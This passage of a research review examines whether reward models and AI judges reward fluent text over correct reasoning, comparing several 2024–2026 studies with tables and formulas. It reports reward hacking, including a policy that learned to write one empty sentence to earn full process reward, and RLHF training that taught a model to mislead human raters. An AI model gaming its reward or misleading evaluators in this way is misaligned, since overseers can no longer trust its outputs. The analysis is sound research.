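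MMS-PRM does not require training a separate reward model, which Lv and colleagues present as its main practical advantage. They describe the loss of accuracy as minor. On MathVista, MMS-PRM scored 67.5%, within a point of the best of four trained process reward models, but on MMMU, a test of university-level questions, its 54.2% was the lowest of the available results, six points behind VisualPRM and seven behind SVIP. The paper does not state whether these systems used the same policy.

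### Adding quality scores to an answer check

Wang and colleagues also used GRPO to train the same three policies on RewardBench 2, with an answer check, DRM's scores or both as the reward. The averages over the 19 tests were:

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 45.4 | 55.4 | 68.4 |
| DRM | 45.4 | 55.3 | 69.6 |
| Both | 47.5 | 56.7 | 70.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that DRM outperforms an answer check here too, but on average it did so only for Qwen3-8B. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone for all three policies, but still did worse than offline DPO with DRM's any-answers pairs. The two experiments used different software and settings, so this isn't a clean comparison of the algorithms.

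Scores fell sharply on preference questions, the kind the policies had trained on, but the averages don't show this. On RM-Bench, where a model has to pick the better of two replies, Qwen3-8B scored 85.4% before training and 72.8% after GRPO with DRM alone. On UltraFeedback, the other preference test, it fell from 71.3% to 65.1%. R1-Distill fell from 71.9% to 65.3% on RM-Bench. With the answer check added, Qwen3-8B scored 83.5% on RM-Bench and R1-Distill scored 69.0%, both still below their scores before training. The shorter GRPO table in the body of the paper omits both preference tests.

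This failure is more striking because the judge had access to the known answers during GRPO. That access also means the "DRM alone" results from GRPO provide little evidence about training without known answers. Only the offline any-answers experiments provide such evidence, and even there, Wang and colleagues had chosen the weights by checking which paths ended in correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues avoided rewarding wrong answers by putting their Thinking Reward Model behind an answer check. This model has 8 billion parameters and learned from 103,000 pairs of correct-answer paths that the larger model DeepSeek-V3.2 had compared. The paper appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2026, a peer-reviewed conference. Its training reward was

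$$r = r_v\,\big(0.8 + 0.2\,\sigma(r_t)\big),$$

where r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r_t is the Thinking Reward Model's score, and σ squeezes that score to between 0 and 1. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1.

In a group with both right and wrong answers, the answer check accounts for most of the difference in reward. If all the answers are right, GRPO's normalisation scales up the small reward differences between paths to a full-strength training signal.

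Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as the answer check alone. That claim is too strong, because if two correct paths earn 0.88 and 0.92, a policy that always writes the first is optimal under the answer check but not under the combined reward. However, the combined reward is still highest for a correct answer whenever the policy can produce one, which is the property that matters for safety.

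They trained three policies on science and mathematics questions. One baseline used the answer check alone. Another put a process reward model, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, into the same formula, so the only difference was the source of the quality score. Average accuracies on five science and general reasoning tests and five mathematics tests were:

| Policy and tests | Untrained | Answer check | With ReasonFlux | With Thinking Reward Model |
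|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science | 10.4 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 14.6 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 20.3 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 34.5 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, science | 22.2 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 16.3 | 20.4 | 23.2 | 24.2 |

Policies trained with the Thinking Reward Model scored 2.0 to 3.9 points higher than those trained with the answer check alone, and 1.0 to 2.4 points higher than the ReasonFlux version. For the Qwen policies, most of the improvement came from the answer check, which accounted for 17.9 of the smallest policy's 21.1-point gain on mathematics. For Llama, the quality score contributed nearly half of the gain on both sets of tests.

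Using the Thinking Reward Model added little training time. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on four processors took 49 hours with it and 44 hours with the answer check alone. These times don't include building the 103,000 labelled pairs.

This design is cleaner than DRM's combined GRPO experiment because fluent wrong answers receive no reward. But the reward model returns one score, and the main experiments never remove any of the four criteria behind its labels. They therefore show that scoring the reasoning path can add to the benefit of an answer check, but not that all four criteria are needed.

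### Tasks without a single correct answer

An answer check doesn't work for requests for advice or an overview of a topic. In *Rewarding Better Thinking*, Liu and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on such requests. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with an outcome reward model that scored the final reply. They then added a reward for reasoning that covered the items on a question's checklist.

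Good reasoning often comes with a good reply, so adding the checklist score directly could reward the same quality twice. When GPT-4o scored both, the correlation between the reply score and the checklist score was between 0.46 and 0.50. Liu and colleagues therefore reward only the part of the checklist score that the reply score doesn't predict:

$$r_{\text{surplus}} = \max(0,\; r_{\text{checklist}} - \alpha\, r_{\text{reply}})$$

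Here α is a running average of the ratio between the two rewards. Suppose a path's checklist reward is 0.75, its reply reward is 0.6 and α is 0.8. The expected checklist reward is 0.48, so the surplus is 0.27. The surplus has a weight of 0.05, so it adds 0.0135 to the total. A bonus that small matters mainly when the replies in a group have nearly equal scores.

GPT-4.1 compared the resulting models' replies to 480 questions from three test sets. The leads below are the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, averaged over the three sets:

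| Policy | Lead over DAPO alone | 95% interval | Lead over the unadjusted checklist reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6 | 0.2 to 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.9 | 1.9 to 17.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 0.6 to 16.7 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | −0.6 to 15.0 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 7.8 | −1.5 to 14.6 | 5.3 |

All five leads are positive, but two of the intervals include zero and two more barely exclude it. Liu and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the pooled questions, which captures variation from the choice of test questions but not from repeating the training.

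Scoring the reasoning with a separate checklist for each question also worked better than giving the whole path a generic rating or using one checklist for all questions. This held on all three test sets, though Liu and colleagues ran the comparison on only one policy, Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that the judge's criteria matter, not just whether reasoning is rewarded.

Longer replies don't seem to explain the gains. The models' reasoning became longer, but their final replies stayed about the same length. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that can correct for length, the checklist reward still raised the win rate for all five policies. Each gain was less than two points, and the gain for Llama-3.1-8B was less than 0.1.

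One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows how training with checklists can change a model's reasoning without making it more rigorous. Asked about the main challenges in education, the trained model begins with a plan to identify categories, give examples, consider the people affected and make the answer comprehensive. This plan would suit almost any broad question. The reply covers more topics than the baseline's, so a judge may reasonably prefer it, but the plan includes no step for checking whether the reply's claims are true.

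### Is the reasoning itself better?

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring flawed reasoning directly. They took responses with correct answers from their offline training sets, told GPT-4o that the answers were correct, and asked it whether the reasoning contained any flaws. For all three policies, DRM's training sets contained substantially fewer correct answers with flawed reasoning than the sets built by checking answers.

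This supports the claim that DRM can choose sounder paths. But GPT-4o examined the training data, not the trained models' new responses, so the test doesn't show that the policies learned to reason more soundly. Another problem is that Wang and colleagues reported counts instead of rates. If they counted chosen paths and compared DRM's any-answers set with the correct-versus-wrong set, DRM's set had fewer correct answers to begin with. Only about 79% of DRM's top-scoring paths for Llama were correct, whereas all the chosen paths in the other set were. The count could then fall by about a fifth with no change in quality.

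Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge the trained policies' reasoning on two mathematics competitions and a science test. It preferred the paths from policies trained with the Thinking Reward Model to those from every baseline. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had also labelled that reward model's training data, so the result shows that the policies learned to write what DeepSeek-V3.2 prefers. Any error it systematically misses would affect both the training and the test.

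The selection experiment is better evidence because it measured accuracy against known answers. Qwen3-8B answered 44.7% of AIME24 questions correctly with one attempt per question. When the Thinking Reward Model picked the best of 16 paths, accuracy rose to 64.0%. The reward model favoured paths with correct answers even though it had never trained on a path with a wrong one.

The gain may come from favouring sound logic, but it may also come from favouring shorter paths, since the reward model's criteria include efficiency and a policy that is failing to solve a problem may write more false starts. The main comparison included two process reward models but no simple rule, such as picking the shortest path or the most common answer. Comparing against such a rule would show how much of the gain requires judging the reasoning.

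Accuracy can also rise after training for reasons other than better reasoning, such as putting the answer in the requested format or finishing within the token limit. The testing method also has a large effect on measured accuracy. In the two studies that tested it, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 39.6% (Wang and colleagues) and 47.6% (Zhang and colleagues) on Math500. This 8.0-point difference is nearly as large as the 8.8 points that Llama gained from DRM. On GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, it scored 31.3% and 16.2%, respectively.

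This does not invalidate the comparisons within a study, because each study tested its own models in the same way. But it means that the scores partly measure how well a model performs under a particular set-up, which training can also improve. In Wang and colleagues' study, R1-Distill's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 66.7% to 86.4% after DRM training on HotpotQA. Questions about documents seem unlikely to have improved its arithmetic that much, so some of the gain may come from better performance under the test set-up.

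All four studies reported gains from training on scores for the reasoning path. They used different policies, data and combining rules, so the gains are unlikely to be an accident of one set-up. Three of the studies also found that such scores added something to a final-answer or final-reply reward, while Lv and colleagues did not compare their system with training on an answer reward alone. But all four relied on model judges to score the paths, and none had experts check the trained policies' reasoning for errors in its main experiments. If the judges tend to miss the same kinds of invalid step, the policies could have learned to make those errors more often while their accuracy still rose.

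Liu and colleagues used a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also preferred the checklist-trained models to the DAPO baselines for all five policies on the smallest test set. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of GPT-4.1. But both judges compared final replies, so their agreement is not evidence that the reasoning was valid.

### Larger models

None of these studies trained a policy with more than 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about 2026's frontier systems. DRM's average gain over the untrained model was 4.9 points for Llama, 3.0 for R1-Distill and 2.4 for Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the three. This might suggest that the benefit disappears as policies improve.

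However, Qwen3-8B had little room to improve on several tests. Before training, it scored 98.5% on one test of code execution and 95.6% on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy rose substantially on harder tests, from 48.0% to 58.1% on GPQA and from 38.0% to 44.7% on AIME24. The Thinking Reward Model's gains over an answer check also did not steadily shrink between the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen policies. The method might therefore help a stronger policy on questions that it often gets wrong.

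Finding a judge is a bigger obstacle. DRM used a judge with 70 billion parameters, MMS-PRM one with 32 billion and the checklist method one with 30 billion. The Thinking Reward Model is small, but its labels came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger than the policies it helped to train. A developer training a frontier system does not have a much stronger model to use as a judge. The judge would have to find errors in the work of a policy at least as capable as itself, on paths that may be far longer than DRM's 8,000-token limit, and these experiments did not test whether a judge can do that.

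## Do reward models pay for fluent text instead of correct reasoning?

Some reward models favour fluent text over correct reasoning, though the effect varies widely between models and tests. Surface fluency means qualities of wording, structure and tone that a text can have whether or not its content is correct. The path in which the museum's opening date is misread as 1918 is just as fluent as the correct one. A reward model that rewards fluency would score the two about equally, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to write more smoothly without reasoning any better.

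### How wording becomes a stand-in for content

Reward models learn from comparisons between responses, and in most comparisons the response with better content is also better written. A writer who understands a problem usually explains it more clearly. Only pairs in which the better response is worse written can teach a reward model to ignore wording, and such pairs are rare.

*RRM* (2024) illustrates this with length. If 80% of winning responses are longer than the losing ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens, which is much easier to learn than detecting an invalid step.

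A reward model that does assess content will still use length if its assessment is imperfect. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which a hidden factor makes some responses both better in content and longer. The simulated preference is twice the content quality plus random noise, so length has no effect on it. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measurement of content quality. A standard regression then gives length a weight of about 0.53.

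The regression gives length a positive weight because the measurement of content is noisy and length helps to estimate the true content. If content were measured exactly, length would add no information and its weight would be about zero. The weight makes predictions more accurate as long as longer responses really are better, but a policy trained on the scores can lengthen its responses without improving them. In the simulation, four units of padding would raise the reward by about 2.1, while one unit of real content raises the true preference by 2.

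### Selecting the best path also selects the judge's errors

Suppose each path's score is its true quality plus a fluency error, the amount by which its wording pushes the score too high or too low. Suppose also that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest-scoring of 20 paths is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean score, or 1.87 × √2 = 2.64 points. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that lead on average, putting both 1.32 standard deviations above their means.

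If the standard deviations are σ_q for quality and σ_e for error, the chosen path's average lead in quality, measured in standard deviations of quality, is

$$1.87 \times \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

Swapping σ_q and σ_e in the numerator gives the lead in error, in standard deviations of error.

| Spread of the error compared with quality | Chosen path's lead in quality | Chosen path's lead in error |
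|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 1.67 | 0.84 |
| Equal | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Twice as wide | 0.84 | 1.67 |

The lowest-scoring path is as far below the mean in quality and fluency error as the highest-scoring path is above it. If quality and error have equal spreads, the chosen and rejected paths therefore differ by 2.64 standard deviations in both. The chosen path has the higher quality in about 99% of such pairs, so checking which path is better would reveal almost no mistakes, even though the chosen path also has the larger fluency error in about 99% of them.

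DPO raises the probability of the whole chosen text, so if that text differs from the rejected one in both reasoning and style, the policy learns from both differences. How much it learns of each probably depends on which is easier to change. A small model can adopt headings and phrases such as "let us verify" more easily than it can learn better algebra.

In this example, sampling more paths raises the leads in quality and error equally. With 100 paths instead of 20, both rise to 1.77. Selection still improves quality, however many paths the developer samples. Quality would fall only if something else went wrong, such as the policy writing text on which the reward model makes larger errors.

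### Tests that vary style and content separately

Many tests of reward models pair a strong model's response with a weak model's, so a reward model can pass by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *RM-Bench* by having GPT-4o write both responses for most pairs. For chat questions, they prompted it to add a factual error to a correct response, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and took one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

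They then wrote each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per question. In the easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style. In the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The results below are the percentages of comparisons in which the correct response scored higher. Guessing would give 50%.

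| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best overall average of nearly 40 reward models, but its accuracy fell by 42 points from the easy comparisons to the hard ones, which differed only in style. On the hard mathematics comparisons, where the wrong solution was more elaborate, it gave the correct solution the higher score only 28.4% of the time. SOLAR did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, which suggests a bias towards plain text. Its high score on the hard comparisons is therefore not evidence that it ignores style.

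An example from Liu and colleagues shows how little a factual error can change the score. A correct sentence that uses Schrödinger's cat to illustrate quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

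In mathematics, these categories do not cleanly separate style from content. GPT-4o produced the concise solutions by summarising longer ones, and a summary may omit steps that a reader needs. Correct solutions averaged 319 tokens in concise form and 720 in the most elaborate form. Reward models may therefore score detailed solutions higher partly because they show more working, although the detailed solution in a hard comparison is still wrong.

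These scores date from October 2024, and reward models have improved since. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, the 2025 dataset behind DRM's coherence judge, averaged up to 82.4% on RM-Bench in the paper that introduced the dataset, compared with 70.1% for the Skywork model. A model with a high average can still be weak on the hard comparisons.

A separate correctness score may not measure correctness. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately. Ideally, correct responses would get higher correctness scores than wrong ones, whatever their length. Liu and colleagues found that this happened only for safety questions, where one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the scores of correct and wrong responses largely overlapped. Any multi-dimensional reward model could have this problem, because a developer can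 name a dimension "correctness" or "coherence" without knowing what determines its scores.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept each reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict human ratings of a response from the model's internal representation of it. In the harder version of the test, which had three rating levels for each quality, the classifier for the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu-2-DPO got 71.2% of coherence ratings right but only 43.8% of correctness ratings.

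The gap is only weak evidence that reward models represent coherence better than correctness, because accuracy also depends on how common each rating is. A classifier can score well by always giving the most common one. In the easier version, with two levels, accuracy was 72.0% for coherence and 70.6% for correctness. Huo and colleagues' baseline, Llama-2-13B-Chat, scored 65.2% for coherence and 37.4% for correctness in the harder version. Tulu-2-DPO was about six points better on both, so preference training does not seem to have favoured coherence.

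### Do reward models follow the logic?

RM-Bench mostly covers reward models trained on preferences. Training a reward model on whether solutions are correct does less to encourage a preference for style, but the model can still rely on other shortcuts. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested such models on mathematics by removing or changing parts of their input.

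In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 64.4% over four benchmarks. The average rose to 66.5% when a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, and to 66.1% when it picked without seeing the question, so most of the gain did not depend on the question. A smaller policy scored 24.8% alone and 35.2% when the reward model picked the best of eight solutions. The latter score fell to 32.2% when the reward model did not see the question, and to 24.0%, slightly worse than no selection, when it saw a question from a different problem.

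Xu and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that reward models assess whether a solution is consistent, not whether it follows from the problem. A written solution usually repeats the quantities in the question, so a reader could find many errors without seeing the question. Swapping the question for another also changed the scores, so the reward model was using the question. In a related test, changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than removing the question did. This is encouraging for cases like the misread museum date, where a number in the path differs from the source.

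In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) compared how restyling and broken logic affect the scores of two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. They used GPT-4o to edit solutions or their questions, then checked that each edit had the intended effect. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
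|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Restyling solutions hardly changed their scores, while breaking their logic changed the scores by very uneven amounts. Solutions with an unsupported assumption lost most of their Qwen score on average, but little of their Skywork score. The Qwen losses also varied widely, with many of these solutions losing their whole score and a substantial number losing almost nothing.

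Tiwari and colleagues call such models "fluency detectors". Their restyling results don't support that name very well, because a fluency detector should react to changes in wording. But all the edited solutions remained fluent, so the test can't show how the models would score clumsy text. It does show that a fluent solution can keep a high score after its logic breaks.

It is unclear whether Skywork or Qwen penalised unrelated questions more. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalised them and Qwen mostly did not, but the averages show a higher penalty for Qwen. The inserted assumptions also may not always have made a solution invalid. The published example adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, which might not affect the calculation. If so, a small penalty could be reasonable.

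Paraphrasing the responses also had little effect on reward models' preferences in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether the models can pick the response that suits a particular user's stated requirements. However, the better responses shared 1.6–1.8 times as much vocabulary with the requirements as the worse ones did, so a reward model could have matched words or topics without assessing whether a response met the requirements. The test also concerns users' preferences, not the validity of reasoning.

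### Human raters can reward the same errors

Better preference data would help only if the raters could detect the errors themselves. Wen and colleagues studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a policy trains on a reward model built from people's preferences. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge whether answers were correct, using answers a model produced before and after this training.

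The training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems. The model's code also became harder to read, and so harder to check. Nobody had instructed the model to mislead people, but it could earn reward by persuading the raters.

More time or the means to run the code would probably have exposed some of these errors. But professional annotators who compare responses also work under time pressure. A reward model trained on their choices will not learn to penalise errors that they regularly miss, even if it fits the preference data perfectly.

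### When the score rises and quality does not

Over-optimisation means training so hard on an imperfect score that the score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2022 by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised text for the smaller models' scores, and tracked the gold score. When they picked the best of n samples, the gold score followed

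$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. KL is the divergence from the original policy, and for the best of n samples it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even while the smaller model's score continues to rise.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 20 samples gives a divergence of 2.05 and a d of 1.43, so the gold score is 0.92. The gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 147 samples, and falls to 0.75 at d = 3. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

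Larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Tiwari and colleagues also cite later work by Coste and colleagues that linked over-optimisation to text unlike the reward model's training data. This would explain why real curves fall when the curve in the earlier example with normal distributions does not. In that example the error had the same spread everywhere, but a policy in training can move towards text that the reward model has never learned to judge.

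In 2026, Tiwari and colleagues tested process reward models in the same way. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. When a small Skywork model provided the score, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.

To find out how much of the reward gain came from wording, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. Wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it is unlikely to reflect many more correct solutions, because accuracy on the training problems was near zero.

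This loss of 0.169 is far larger than the 0.02 loss from rephrasing in the earlier test. The two tests used different sizes of the Skywork model, which may explain part of the difference. But training also searches for wording that the reward model scores too highly, whereas the earlier test only rephrased ordinary solutions. A reward model that seems insensitive to style before training can therefore still reward style during training.

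With the Qwen model as the judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This judge checks for wrong steps, and a solution's score is its lowest step score, so a solution with no mathematics has no wrong step and gets the full score. The policy could raise its score without solving the problem, which is the same weakness that leads to rewarding fluent text, although fluency had little to do with this failure.

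The experiment was a severe test. AIME problems are far too hard for such a small policy, which produced few correct solutions to reinforce, and the reward didn't include an answer check. The results show that process reward models can fail badly under these conditions, but not how often they fail with stronger policies or combined rewards.

### How exposed is DRM?

DRM could plausibly reward fluent text over correct reasoning, because its coherence score includes fluency and comes from a judge trained on human preferences. Coherence has a weight of 0.7 and would account for 91% of the variation in the total score if the three normalised scores were uncorrelated. The path with the highest total out of 20 would on average lie 1.78 standard deviations above the mean on coherence, 0.51 on relevance and 0.25 on confidence. Relevance and confidence could therefore do little to correct an error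 in the coherence score.

The strongest evidence against the worry that reward models favour fluent text over correct reasoning is that, for Llama, the coherence score picked many more correct answers than chance on both RewardBench 2 and HotpotQA. But a judge that assessed only the prose could get a similar result, because clear writing and correct reasoning are correlated. When a policy's reasoning goes wrong, the policy tends to contradict itself, restart or change the subject, and a false step can lead to a visible contradiction later. A judge that penalises those signs will reject many wrong paths without checking any facts.

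The HotpotQA result deserves more weight, because it is easier to choose the better of two replies for a bad reason than to guess a name. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right reply but justified it with a flawed critique 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The same paper found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare in mathematics. This conflicts with the much higher share that Ding and colleagues' judge flagged, though the problems and judges were different.

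The main DRM training data consist of choices between two replies, so they probably include many correct answers with flawed reasoning. GPT-4o found fewer such cases in DRM's training sets, which is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-4o may make the same errors as the coherence judge.

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to test the trained policies as judges, so the results don't measure the style bias of DRM's own scores. After offline training with the weighted mix, all three policies did slightly better than before. With coherence alone, R1-Distill and Qwen3-8B did slightly worse. Both fell sharply after GRPO with DRM's scores as the only reward.

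We would expect such a fall if long training against the coherence judge had taught the policies to value style. Offline training would then do less damage, because the policy cannot keep searching for text that the judge overvalues. If style was the cause, accuracy should have fallen most on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, but the paper reports only overall accuracy, not separate results for easy, normal and hard comparisons. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the decline, and it could have another cause, such as a change in how the policies compare replies.

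Other results from the same GRPO runs are hard to explain if the policy learned only to write well. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 46.7% on AIME24 and from 48.0% to 57.6% on GPQA. R1-Distill also improved on grade-school mathematics, but its accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA with supporting documents fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Its reasoning may have become less faithful to the documents, or its answers may have become wordier, which would lower the score because the test accepts only an exact match.

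The correlation between clear writing and correct reasoning is also likely to weaken during training. Before training, hesitation or contradiction in a path is a useful sign of an error. If the policy learns to remove the hesitations but still makes the error, the judge can no longer use them to detect it. The selection results come from untrained policies, so they do not show how well the coherence score picks correct answers after a policy has learned to raise it.

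## What keeps the scores tied to correctness?

Developers can reduce the risk of rewarding fluent but incorrect reasoning through the way they train and test the reward model and monitor it while the policy trains. Experiments support several such safeguards, but none guarantees that a high-scoring path is sound.

### Training on ratings and comparisons together

A reward model trained only on which of two responses people preferred gets no information about why. Ratings of separate attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, supply some of that information. But good ratings are scarce, so models trained on ratings alone are often weak. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues train one model, SMORM, on both kinds of data.

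SMORM converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, f. One set of weights, w, turns f into an overall score, and another, W, turns it into a score for each attribute. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(w^\top(f_{\text{chosen}} - f_{\text{rejected}})\big) + \lVert W^\top f - r\rVert^2,$$

where r is the list of attribute ratings. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is the squared error in predicting the ratings. Both scores depend on the same f, so f has to carry information about the attributes as well as the overall preference. The comparisons and the ratings can come from different responses.

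Zhang and colleagues tested whether this prevents over-optimisation on unfamiliar prompts. They trained reward models on one collection of preferences and optimised a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from another. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the second collection supplied the "gold" score. With SMORM, the gold score rose both during reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of up to 405 responses. It fell during reinforcement learning with ODIN, an earlier method that scores quality and length separately, so correcting for length alone was not enough.

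In the best-of-n test, averaging the scores of a preference model and a separate attribute model worked less well than using the ordinary preference model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weak attribute model. When they built the reward models on a stronger 7-billion-parameter model, even ordinary training showed no clear over-optimisation on the unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still did better. But the gold score comes from a model of preferences, so a higher score does not prove that the responses became more correct.

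On RewardBench, joint training raised the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter model's overall score from 68.2% to 72.8% with the larger training set and from 64.2% to 71.0% with the smaller one. On RM-Bench, which varies style separately from content, it raised the accuracy of the model's attribute scores from 50.2% to 55.1% with the larger set. Guessing gives 50%, so these scores were still poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The best RM-Bench result was 64.4%, for a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 52.0% without joint training.

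Zhang and colleagues also prove that a response with overall score s has an average attribute score of at least cs − ε, for some constants c and ε. This guarantees very little, because they assume that the numbers in f are bounded. Both scores are therefore bounded too, and the inequality holds for any two such scores if ε is large enough. The attribute score is also the model's own prediction, which can be wrong.

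### Checking the judge's reasons

Some judge models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so developers can check both. In one example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user requested advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. A human expert preferred the second of two responses, partly because the first omitted the game's name and exceeded the limit. The model o3-mini also chose the second, but it praised that response's emojis and labels and matched none of the expert's four reasons. The larger model o3 matched three.

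Wang and colleagues call this kind of agreement rationale consistency. They used GPT-5 to split experts' written explanations into separate reasons and kept cases with three to seven reasons. The judge lists its five most important reasons, and another model scores how well each one matches an expert's reason, from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one of the expert's, so a vague remark cannot count as a match for several. Rationale consistency is the total matching score divided by the number of expert reasons, averaged over all cases.

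The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. o3 and o3-mini gave about equally accurate verdicts, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Replacing the matching model hardly changed the scores.

To train judges, Wang and colleagues multiply a reward for the reasons by a reward for the verdict:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The outcome reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The rationale reward gives more credit to matches near the top of the judge's list. If an expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the matches come fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. Unlike R1-Reward's gate, this formula also gives nothing for a right verdict if none of the reasons match.

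| Judge | Training reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

JudgeBench tests judges on difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. The larger judge's accuracy on the benchmark's mathematics questions did not change, so the gain came from other subjects, especially code.

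Rewarding only the judge's verdicts made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised consistency to 0.37 and reduced that share to below 0.1%. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

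A judge can lose marks for finding an error that the expert missed. If a judge's first two reasons match two of the expert's four, it scores 0.5. If it lists a real error that the expert missed, followed by the same two matches, it scores 0.29. The method therefore depends on careful experts. It also needs their written reasons for every training case, and Wang and colleagues warn that current models are not yet reliable substitutes for experts.

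### Training on contrast pairs

A contrast pair isolates one difference between two responses. Suppose a reward model gives c points for correct reasoning and f points for fluent prose. The table shows the probability the model assigns to the correct path being preferred.

| Correct path against wrong path | Score difference | c = 0.5, f = 1.5 | c = 1.5, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent against plain | c + f | 0.88 | 0.88 |
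| Same style | c | 0.62 | 0.82 |
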